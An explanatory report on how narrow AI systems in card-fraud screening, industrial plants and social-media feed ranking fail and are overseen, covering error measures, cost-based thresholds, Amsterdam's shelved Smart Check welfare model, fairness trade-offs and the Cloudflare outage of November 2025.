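# Failures and oversight of narrow AI in fraud detection, infrastructure and content ranking

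## What do these systems do, and what counts as a failure?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that does one task, or a few very similar ones. Banks use it to estimate whether a card payment is fraudulent, power plants use it to notice when a generator is running oddly, and social networks use it to decide which post to show first. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the field by 96 experts, contrasts it with general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, which can handle a wide range of tasks. The report also distinguishes an AI model, the mathematical core that turns an input into an output, from an AI system. The system is the model plus everything around it, including the databases that feed it, the rules that act on its output and the screens that people look at. The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because a bank can decline a good payment even though its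 model works as designed.

Most of these systems exist because people cannot keep up with the volume. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024. Yet fraud is so rare among payments that checking each one by hand would cost far too much, so models do the screening.

### A payment, a sensor reading and a post

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the payments company Ant International screens card payments. For each payment, a "feature platform" first gathers the features, which are the facts the model takes as input: the amount and other details of the payment, the recent history of the user, the card and the device, and a precomputed summary of the user's links to other users. Fetching the histories typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. The model then turns the features into a score for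 how risky the payment looks, which takes about 47 milliseconds on average. A "strategy platform" combines the score with the company's current rules and returns a decision. The whole sequence has to finish within 250 milliseconds.

That last step needs a threshold, the value above which the system flags a case or acts on it. Ant limits interventions to 0.5% of payments, which in effect sets the threshold at the value that separates the riskiest 0.5% from the rest.

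Benefit claims are processed in much the same way, but more slowly. The features come from the application and government records, and a claim with a high score typically goes to an investigator. Instead of a learned model, some agencies use data-matching programs, which compare two sets of records and flag mismatches, or fixed-rule systems, which apply a test written by an official. These programs can do the same damage as a bad model, but retraining can't fix them because they were never trained.

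Industrial sites run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes such as power, water and transport. Engineers often describe an OT site with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels, from plant-floor sensors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses those levels to show where AI is used.

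A sensor at level 0 measures a generator's vibration. At level 1, a small industrial computer called the local controller regulates the machine. Some modern controllers also run a lightweight pre-trained model that can detect an abnormal reading on the spot. The supervisory system at level 2 shows an operator the readings from a whole process or production line. A model there compares the readings with what it has learned to treat as normal and raises an alarm when they deviate. At level 3, which covers the site, a database called a historian collects the readings, and a model can use them to predict when the generator will need maintenance. CISA's guidance describes a fictional case of this kind, in which the aim is to detect failures 30 days ahead and the requirements include keeping false alarms rare so that operators do not tire of them. At levels 4 and 5, AI mostly helps with business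 processes and with detecting security threats.

A post goes through more steps before it reaches a screen. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps at LinkedIn. First, several sources supply candidate posts. This stage is already selective. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) describes one LinkedIn model that scores tens of thousands of candidates for a single request. A larger ranking model then takes the remaining posts, typically about 500, and predicts how likely the member is to linger on, like, comment on or share each one. The system combines these probabilities into one weighted score, sorts the posts by that score, and applies final business rules to the list.

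The feed on X works similarly. According to the documentation of its published ranking code (X, 2026), it draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from everyone else. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts by muted authors, and a model then predicts 15 possible reactions to each remaining post. Predicted hostile reactions, such as blocking the author or reporting the post, lower a post's score. X also lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, then checks the top posts for spam, violence and deleted material.

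### Systems that advise and systems that act

The systems at Ant and LinkedIn act alone. Nobody at Ant looks at a payment during those 250 milliseconds, and nobody at LinkedIn approves the order of a feed. The benefit system in the example above only advises an investigator, who decides on the claim. Both arrangements occur in industrial plants. The CISA guidance distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations that engineers can put through their usual approval process, from active AI, which directly influences the controls. It advises caution with active AI because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it, and recommends limiting active control unless a human is in the loop.

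A system that only advises people still, in practice, makes the decision by itself in every case it doesn't flag. An investigator sees only the claims that the system flags, and an operator who relies on an alarm gets no warning when the detector misses a problem.

### Counting right and wrong results

The standard way to count a system's errors is a confusion matrix, a table that compares the system's decisions with the correct ones. The one below covers 100,000 imaginary payments.

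| | System flags it | System lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payment | 60 (true positives) | 140 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Harmless payment | 440 (false positives) | 99,360 (true negatives) | 99,800 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, which in this table is 200 of 100,000, or 0.2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 60 of 500, or 12%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, here 60 of 200, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, here 440 of 99,800, or about 0.44%. People easily confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which here is 88%.

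These figures are invented but plausible. The 0.5% of payments flagged is Ant's budget, the recall is close to that of the best model in Ant's live test, and the base rate is near the 0.17% that Zeng and colleagues give for a public dataset of card transactions. Base rates differ a lot between tasks, though. Their benchmark also includes a set of online payments with 3.5% fraud and a set of loans of which 20% ended in default.

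The table also shows why accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is a poor measure of a system's usefulness. This system is right 99.42% of the time, but a useless system that flagged nothing would be right 99.8% of the time.

The same counting works for a plant's alarms and for the filters that remove spam from a feed, but it works badly for the order of the feed because nobody has a record of the correct order. Evaluators can only compare the ranking with what users did next.

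### Five kinds of failure

A system can give wrong results even when nothing is broken. In the table above, the model ran as intended, the data was intact and nobody tampered with anything, yet the model still flagged 440 legitimate payments. A wrong result on an ordinary case is the simplest kind of failure. Changing the threshold only changes how many legitimate payments are flagged and how many fraudulent ones are missed.

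Other failures start in the components around the model. For example, a feature may reach the model late, a database field may change its format, or the software may send requests to the wrong version of the model. *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) argues that most AI failures in live use begin this way, but it is an opinion piece and counts no incidents, so the "most" is hard to assess. Hertel and colleagues recomputed the scores of past LinkedIn sessions, compared them with the scores the live system had produced, and found numerous bugs in the live system. Many of the problems came from features that differed between the live system and the recomputation. A cascade occurs when a fault like this causes errors or stoppages in components that depend on the faulty one.

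Drift and feedback loops take longer to show. Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when the data a system receives no longer resemble its training data, for example because fraudsters change their tactics or a factory alters its production process. A feedback loop occurs when a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily on members' reactions to posts that earlier rankings helped select. In fraud detection, a company that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent. Ant avoided this problem in the first eight weeks of its live test by having the competing models score payments without intervening, then waiting to see which payments were fraudulent.

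A model can also predict the wrong target very well, and making it more accurate does not fix the problem. LinkedIn judges its feed mainly by time spent and by the number of likes, comments and reshares. Its new ranking model raised time spent by 2.10% and the number of those interactions by 3.52%. These gains don't establish whether members found the feed more useful, and a company could in principle improve both measures while making its feed worse for the people reading it.

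People also cause failures deliberately. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to change the system's result. The attacker's options are limited. As Zeng and colleagues point out, a fraudster may be able to influence transaction details or what an application form says, but cannot freely rewrite credit-bureau records or the platform's internal risk scores. Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone alters the data a system learns from to change its later results.

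One incident can involve several of these kinds of failure. A new fraud technique, for instance, is an altered input when it first appears and a cause of drift once thousands of people use it. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because they need different repairs. Moving the threshold does not fix a stale feature, and retraining on fresh data can make a feedback loop worse.

### How far general-purpose models have entered these roles

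Many companies now build this sort of system on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once on a lot of data and then adapts to many uses. In payments, the data are usually transactions, not text. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, summarises two such models: PRAGMA, trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users, and Visa's TREASURE, trained on six billion card transactions.

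Whether these systems count as general-purpose AI depends partly on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term to models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Under the 2025 edition's definition, a general-purpose model remains one after a company adapts it to a narrower job, and a model can qualify by doing sufficiently distinct tasks within a single field. A payment model that scores fraud, recommends merchants and routes payments is a borderline case. The fraud-screening system that a company builds around it still does one job and can fail in all the ways described above.

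The newer models have performed better in tests so far. From June to October 2026 Ant randomly assigned live payments to its foundation model, which has about 7 billion parameters, or to one of two existing models, a neural network and a gradient-boosted tree model (which adds up the results of many small decision trees). In the first stage, the 0.5% of payments that the foundation model scored as riskiest contained 29.79% of the payments that turned out bad, compared with 16.52% for the neural network and 7.39% for the tree model. Even the foundation model therefore missed about 70% of the bad payments when only the riskiest 0.5% were flagged. In the second stage the models made real decisions, and Han and colleagues found that the share of money lost to chargebacks (payments that the customer's bank reverses) was 28.28% lower with the foundation model than with the tree model. *TREASURE*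 (2025) reports that Visa's model outperformed the company's deployed detector of abnormal behaviour by 111%, and *TransactionGPT* (2025) reports a 22% gain over a large payment network's production model on an anomaly-detection measure.

Zeng and colleagues write that gradient-boosted trees, an older method, remain a common choice for live fraud detection. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey of 352 financial firms by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, lists fraud scoring among the typical uses of classical machine learning. About three quarters of the firms were at least piloting classical machine learning, and similar shares were at least piloting generative AI (69% of fintech companies and 75% of traditional institutions). The survey does not break fraud detection down by type of model, so it does not show how many fraud scores now come from generative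 AI. An earlier survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that foundation models made up 17% of AI uses in British finance. This figure cannot be compared with the 2026 figures to show a trend, because it is a share of uses rather than of firms.

Large language models (LLMs), the text-based models behind chatbots, have mostly taken on peripheral roles. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests LLM agents on 16,140 past payments that earlier screening had let through. The sample keeps every fraudulent payment but only some of the legitimate ones, which raises the fraud rate to about 5%, so the agents' precision on this sample would not carry over to live traffic.

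LinkedIn's engineers tried writing out each post and its statistics as text, asking an LLM "Will the member click on this post?" and using the probability of a "Yes" as the prediction. The LLM did well on posts from outside a member's network, but it handled numbers and the strength of relationships between members poorly, and it never beat the existing model in live tests. LinkedIn instead chose a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies LLMs, and trained it on members' past reactions. It still uses a small LLM to condense members' profiles into numbers, which help most with members who have little history. X also predicts reactions with a transformer, which it adapted from the code of Grok-1, a language model. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes an LLM agent that adjusts the feed from a conventional ranking system to what users say they want.

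Plants have adopted AI more cautiously. According to the CISA guidance, they typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 of the Purdue model and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies say LLMs should almost never be used for safety decisions, because an LLM can give an operator a plausible but false answer.

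## Why are so many alerts false, and what does the threshold decide?

Most of the payments a fraud detector flags are legitimate, even when the detector is good. Fraud is so rare that wrongly flagging a small share of legitimate payments produces more alerts than catching every fraudulent one would.

In the public card dataset mentioned earlier, 0.17% of payments are fraudulent. At that rate, a million payments would include 1,700 fraudulent ones and 998,300 legitimate ones. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 1,530 of the frauds and also flag 9,983 legitimate payments. Only 1,530 of its 11,513 alerts are correct, so its precision is about 13%. The first row of the table shows this case, and each of the other rows changes one number.

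| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | 90% | 1% | 1,530 | 9,983 | 13.3% |
| 0.17% | 100% | 1% | 1,700 | 9,983 | 14.6% |
| 0.17% | 90% | 0.1% | 1,530 | 998 | 60.5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

Catching every fraud would barely improve precision, because it would add only 170 correct alerts while nearly 10,000 false ones remained. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would help far more. The last row shows the same detector when fraud is rarer, for example because criminals have moved to another bank. A larger share of its alerts would then be false.

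For the same reason, precision on a test set can mislead. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, tested a new model on data from the Spanish bank BBVA. At a recall of at least 89%, its precision was 41%, compared with about 12% for the bank's system at the time. But the test used only cards with fraud at some point, so about 2.3% of the payments were fraudulent. If the model kept the same recall and false positive rate (2.96%) on traffic with 0.17% fraud, its precision would be about 5%.

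### Measuring a detector when fraud is rare

A detector that flags nothing can be more accurate than a working one. This also affects training, because most standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, explain that if only 1% of the training cases are positive, such an algorithm will probably label everything negative. That would often be the right answer if accuracy were the goal.

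Researchers therefore often report PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, they lower the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plot precision against recall at each step. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Suppose a model ranks ten payments by risk, and the two frauds among them come first and fourth. Precision is 1 out of 1 when the threshold reaches the first fraud and 2 out of 4 when it reaches the second, so the average is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the base rate, which is 0.0017 for the card payments above.

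An older measure, ROC-AUC, uses the false positive rate instead of precision, and it can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. A detector with 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate has a ROC-AUC of about 0.95 or more, close to the perfect score of 1, even though 87% of its alerts are false. But PR-AUC rises and falls with the base rate, so scores from datasets with different fraud rates are not comparable. It also averages over many thresholds that no bank would use, so a bank still needs to know the precision and recall at the threshold it has chosen.

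### Choosing the threshold by cost

Where to set the threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, c_FP the cost of flagging a legitimate payment, and c_FN the cost of letting a fraudulent one through. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when the first number is smaller than the second, which gives this rule:

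flag if p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false alarm costs €5 and a missed fraud costs €95, the threshold is 5/(5 + 95), or 5%. Costs of €50 and €950 give the same threshold, because only the ratio matters. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies this reasoning to card payments. A bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. For a $1,000 payment, wrongly refusing leaves the bank $40 worse off than approving, and wrongly approving leaves it $1,020 worse off than refusing. The bank should therefore refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above a threshold of 40/1,060, or 3.8%. For a $10 payment, the threshold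 is about 40%. The bank should refuse a $1,000 payment with a 5% chance of being fraudulent but approve a $10 payment with a 35% chance.

Costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticises the cost table supplied with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants for setting the cost of rejecting a good customer at 1 and the cost of rejecting a bad one at 0. The two costs should be equal, because the bank lends nothing in either case and its cash flow is the same. The table should instead count the profit from a good customer as a benefit of approving them.

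The threshold also depends on whose costs the rule counts. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the legitimate payments BBVA blocked would never go through on the same card, and that the bank would lose a 1.75% fee on each of those. Blocking a legitimate €100 payment would then cost the bank about 88 cents on average, while missing a fraudulent one would cost it €100. With these costs, the rule gives a threshold of about 0.9%, so the bank would block payments that are 99% likely to be legitimate. The calculation leaves out the merchant's lost sale and the customer's embarrassment at the till. When the researchers adjusted their threshold for the amounts at stake, the estimated losses fell from about €678,000 to €255,000, but the number of false positives rose from 53,592 to 133,254. That was still 54% fewer than BBVA's own system produced.

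The rule works only if the score is a real probability, but many models produce scores that only rank cases correctly. For those models, Ling and Sheng describe testing many thresholds on past cases and keeping the one with the lowest cost. Ant's fixed budget of 0.5% of payments also needs only a ranking, but it involves no explicit comparison of the two costs.

### False declines in practice

In the payments industry, a false decline is a legitimate payment that a system refuses. According to PYMNTS's *56% of Consumers Have Faced a False Payment Decline* (2026), more than half of consumers have had one, but this figure doesn't show how often false declines happen per payment. That rate could be low. If a system wrongly refuses 0.1% of legitimate payments at random, a customer who makes 820 payments has a 56% chance of at least one false decline.

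According to figures from the payments company Adyen, cited by American Banker, half of merchants report false declines and total fraud losses fell by 20% in 2025. Visa, drawing on a 2026 survey of merchants, writes that false positives are still rising although fraud has declined for a second year. Falling fraud alone would lower precision, as in the last row of the table above, but would hardly change the number of false positives. A rise in that number suggests stricter thresholds, worse models or more payments. The survey, the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), found that merchants' fraud teams were split about evenly between reducing fraud, improving the customer's experience and cutting costs as their top priority. In earlier years far fewer had put costs first.

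Some companies report large improvements. PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026) reports that the gift card exchange Raise's chargeback rate fell from 0.53% to 0.29% after it adopted custom models from the fraud-prevention company Sardine. The share of orders needing manual review fell from as much as 18% to 0.25%. These results come from one company using one supplier, and they don't rule out a rise in wrongly refused orders, because chargebacks reflect only the fraud that got through.

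### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A false positive can do much more harm to a benefit claimant than to a shopper whose card is declined. In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the screening. It wanted investigators to open fewer cases and find errors in a larger share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

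The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns the effect of each feature separately and adds the effects up, so people can see how much each feature contributed to a score. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigation.

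Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations, whose outcomes may have carried over the biases of the people who ran them. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than 50% of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, nearly the opposite of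 the model's pattern.

The developers then tried reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants among the applications that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among those that had not. This weakened the statistical link between a non-Western nationality and a deserved investigation, and the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups.

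A live pilot followed in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, while the *Researchworthiness* page of the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives April to July. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications. It led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men.

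Chance may explain part of that reversal. As an invented example, suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 122 women and 100 men. That is 22% more women than men, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine even if the model treated both groups alike. The pilot was too small to measure bias precisely.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

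### What a score of 0.56 meant

The gap between 50% and 7% probably explains many of the excess investigations. A model trained on data in which half the cases are positive will give scores that are too high in a population where positives are rare. Elkan proves a formula for correcting these scores. It follows from Bayes' rule and is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

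A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. At a base rate of 50%, the odds before looking at any features are 1, and at a base rate of 7% they are 0.07/0.93, or 0.075. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives corrected odds of 0.096, so an application that just crossed Smart Check's threshold would have had about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. For the threshold to correspond to a 56% chance, the city would have had to set it at about 0.94.

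Under the cost rule, a true 56% threshold makes sense if a wrongful investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed error. A 9% threshold makes sense only if a missed error is about ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation, which is hard to reconcile with a project meant to spare people needless investigations.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the 7% is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows what share deserved investigation. Elkan's formula also assumes that only the base rate has changed, so the harmless cases in training should resemble harmless cases in general. In Amsterdam they probably didn't, because the training cases had already looked suspicious enough for somebody to investigate. Still, Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have fixed this by raising it. The change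 in bias is harder to explain.

### Four measures of fairness

Whether Smart Check was biased, and against whom, depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model, before reweighting. The figures below scale those rates to 10,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 2,088 | 3,536 |
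| Wrongly flagged | 1,370 | 1,768 |
| Missed | 2,614 | 2,435 |
| Correctly left alone | 3,928 | 2,261 |

Four common measures of fairness divide these numbers in different ways. A system counts as fair by a given measure if the two groups have the same value.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | all flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
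| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all who deserved no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate (100% minus precision), because a larger share of the Dutch people it flagged had done nothing wrong.

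The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't protect innocent people in the two groups equally. In these data, 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants counted as deserving investigation, so a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group was innocent. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 28% chance of being flagged and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance.

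### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Could a better model have satisfied all of these measures? Two results set limits. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from an equation that holds for any yes-or-no classification:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

Suppose two groups have different base rates and the system has the same precision in both. If recall is also the same, every term on the right is equal except the base rate, so the false positive rates must differ. The system therefore cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, unless it never raises a false alarm or never catches a real case.

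Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had called it biased because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

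*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about three conditions on the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out positive. The average score of people who turn out positive should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. They can hold approximately only if one of those two situations approximately holds. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgment, so Amsterdam's caseworkers face the same limit.

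Lighthouse Reports goes further than either theorem by calling it "mathematically guaranteed" that, when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will increase the gap in false discovery rates, in statistical parity or in both. The theorems rule out full equality on certain sets of measures, but they don't imply that every improvement on one measure makes another worse, and neither deals with statistical parity.

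A new feature can narrow the gaps between two groups' results even when their base rates stay unequal. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 in A and 400 in B deserve investigation. A model correctly flags 100 people in A and 200 in B, and wrongly flags 80 in A and 240 in B. If the developers add a feature that clears half of the people wrongly flagged in group B and changes nothing else, the gap in false positive rates falls from 30 percentage points to 10, the gap in false discovery rates from 10 to 7, and the gap in the share flagged from 26 to 14.

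In Amsterdam, reweighting narrowed the gap in wrongful flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which neither theorem predicts. These results come from one method on one dataset, and better features or labels might have avoided some of them.

### Should Amsterdam have carried on?

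Members of the Smart Check team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Their case was reasonable, because the excess of alerts had a simple remedy and stopping meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, told reporters for an article republished by the Pulitzer Center that stopping was also a decision in favour of a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people when nobody had tried systematically to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city had promised a report on that bias but postponed it several times.

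The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The low base rate partly supports this argument. At 3%, almost four of every five alerts from a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would be false. But Smart Check was looking for errors in general, which are more common than fraud, and caseworkers who look for rare cases have the same problem.

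Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. De Zwart also questioned whether a government may use people's past behaviour to judge what they will do next, which more accurate predictions would not settle.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who examined fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, found that they can measure a difference between groups but can't establish whether there is a good reason for it, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. Amnesty International thinks the Dutch government has done so badly with such algorithms that it might be better to stop using them altogether. Weerts partly agrees, but thinks they could work in some cases if people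 build them properly. That takes lawyers and experts in the field as well as data scientists, and Weerts doubts that it is always the most efficient use of the money. Safeguards may not win over the people affected either, since a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

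The city was right to take Smart Check off live applications, because the pilot found no benefit to justify the extra investigations. The pilot doesn't show that a model with a corrected threshold would also have failed. The city could have tested one on closed cases, at no risk to applicants, and compared it with caseworkers on the same files. However, Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

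## How does one error spread through a system?

An error in a database, a supplier's data feed or anything else that many decisions depend on can harm thousands of people before anybody finds the cause, whereas a false alarm on one payment harms one customer.

The original error can be tiny. Suppose a bank's fraud model uses the time since a card's last payment, and the team that runs the payments database starts recording that time in milliseconds instead of seconds without telling the fraud team. The database still works, but the model now receives numbers a thousand times too large. If the bank flags every payment above a fixed score, the number of alerts will probably jump or collapse, and somebody will investigate. If it flags the riskiest 0.5% of payments, as Ant does, the number of alerts will stay the same, but many will be for the wrong payments.

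### Why small errors travel

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), a Google paper, described this kind of hidden dependence. A model often takes its inputs from systems that other teams own and can change at any time. Other teams may also use the model's output without telling its owners, so a change to the model can disrupt systems its owners don't know about. Programmers have tools for tracing dependencies between pieces of code, but tools for tracing data dependencies were much rarer at the time. Because a model blends its inputs, a change in one can alter the weight of all the others after retraining, which the paper summarized as "changing anything changes everything". One remedy is to freeze a copy of an input and use it until someone has tested the new version, although the frozen copy slowly goes out of date.

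Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) called the harm that builds up downstream when people neglect problems in data "data cascades". They interviewed 53 people who build AI for high-stakes uses in India, Africa and the United States, and 92% had experienced at least one cascade. The problems tended to surface late, often after the system was in use. The researchers partly blamed incentives, because work on models earns more recognition than work on data. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the 92% doesn't measure how many AI projects suffer a cascade.

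The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more general explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other risky technologies. Perrow argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems with two properties. The parts interact in ways nobody planned and operators can't readily see. The system is also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to intervene.

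Errors spread faster when updates are distributed automatically, because an update that reaches every machine within seconds leaves no time to notice that it is bad. A check between two steps stops some errors and slows the rest, so removing it can turn a known flaw in the data into large-scale harm. Shared components spread an error further, to organisations that have nothing else in common.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

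Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. When it fails, many unrelated sites fail with it. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. Customers use the scores to decide which bots to let in.

The model depends on a feature file, which lists the traits of a request that the model should consider. In a post-mortem published on the day of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) explained that a database query produced a new file every five minutes. The network then copied the file to all its machines so the detector could keep up with new kinds of bot.

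At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the permissions on that database as part of a reasonable effort to make it more secure. Users could already access a second set of tables underneath the ones they normally queried, and the change let them see the descriptions of those tables too. But the query that generated the feature file looked up a table's columns using only the table's name, without specifying the database. Where it had previously returned one list of columns, it now also returned the columns of the underlying table, which filled the feature file with duplicate rows.

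Cloudflare's traffic software reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit had seemed high enough, but the file with the duplicates exceeded it. Doubling 60 features gives only 120, and the post-mortem doesn't explain how the file got past 200.

The effect on visitors depended on the version of the proxy, the program that handles each request. The newer version, FL2, crashed because the file was over the limit, and visitors got error pages. The older version, FL, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. A low score indicates a bot, so customers who automatically blocked bots turned away large numbers of human visitors. Customers on FL who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

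The failure then reached products that had little to do with bots. A storage service and a login service were affected because they relied on the proxy. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from programs, stopped loading. The company's dashboard uses Turnstile on its login page, so most customers could not log in to change their settings. Debugging tools that collect extra details about each error used so much computing power that they slowed the traffic still getting through. An email filter lost one of its sources on suspicious addresses and became worse at detecting spam. ThousandEyes' *The Internet Report* (2025) lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the many outside services affected.

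The pattern of the failures made the cause hard to find. The permissions change was spreading gradually through the database machines, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a machine that already had the change. Every file, good or bad, went to the whole network, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. Staff suspected a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a network with traffic. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on entirely separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence at about the same time, and this made an attack seem more likely.

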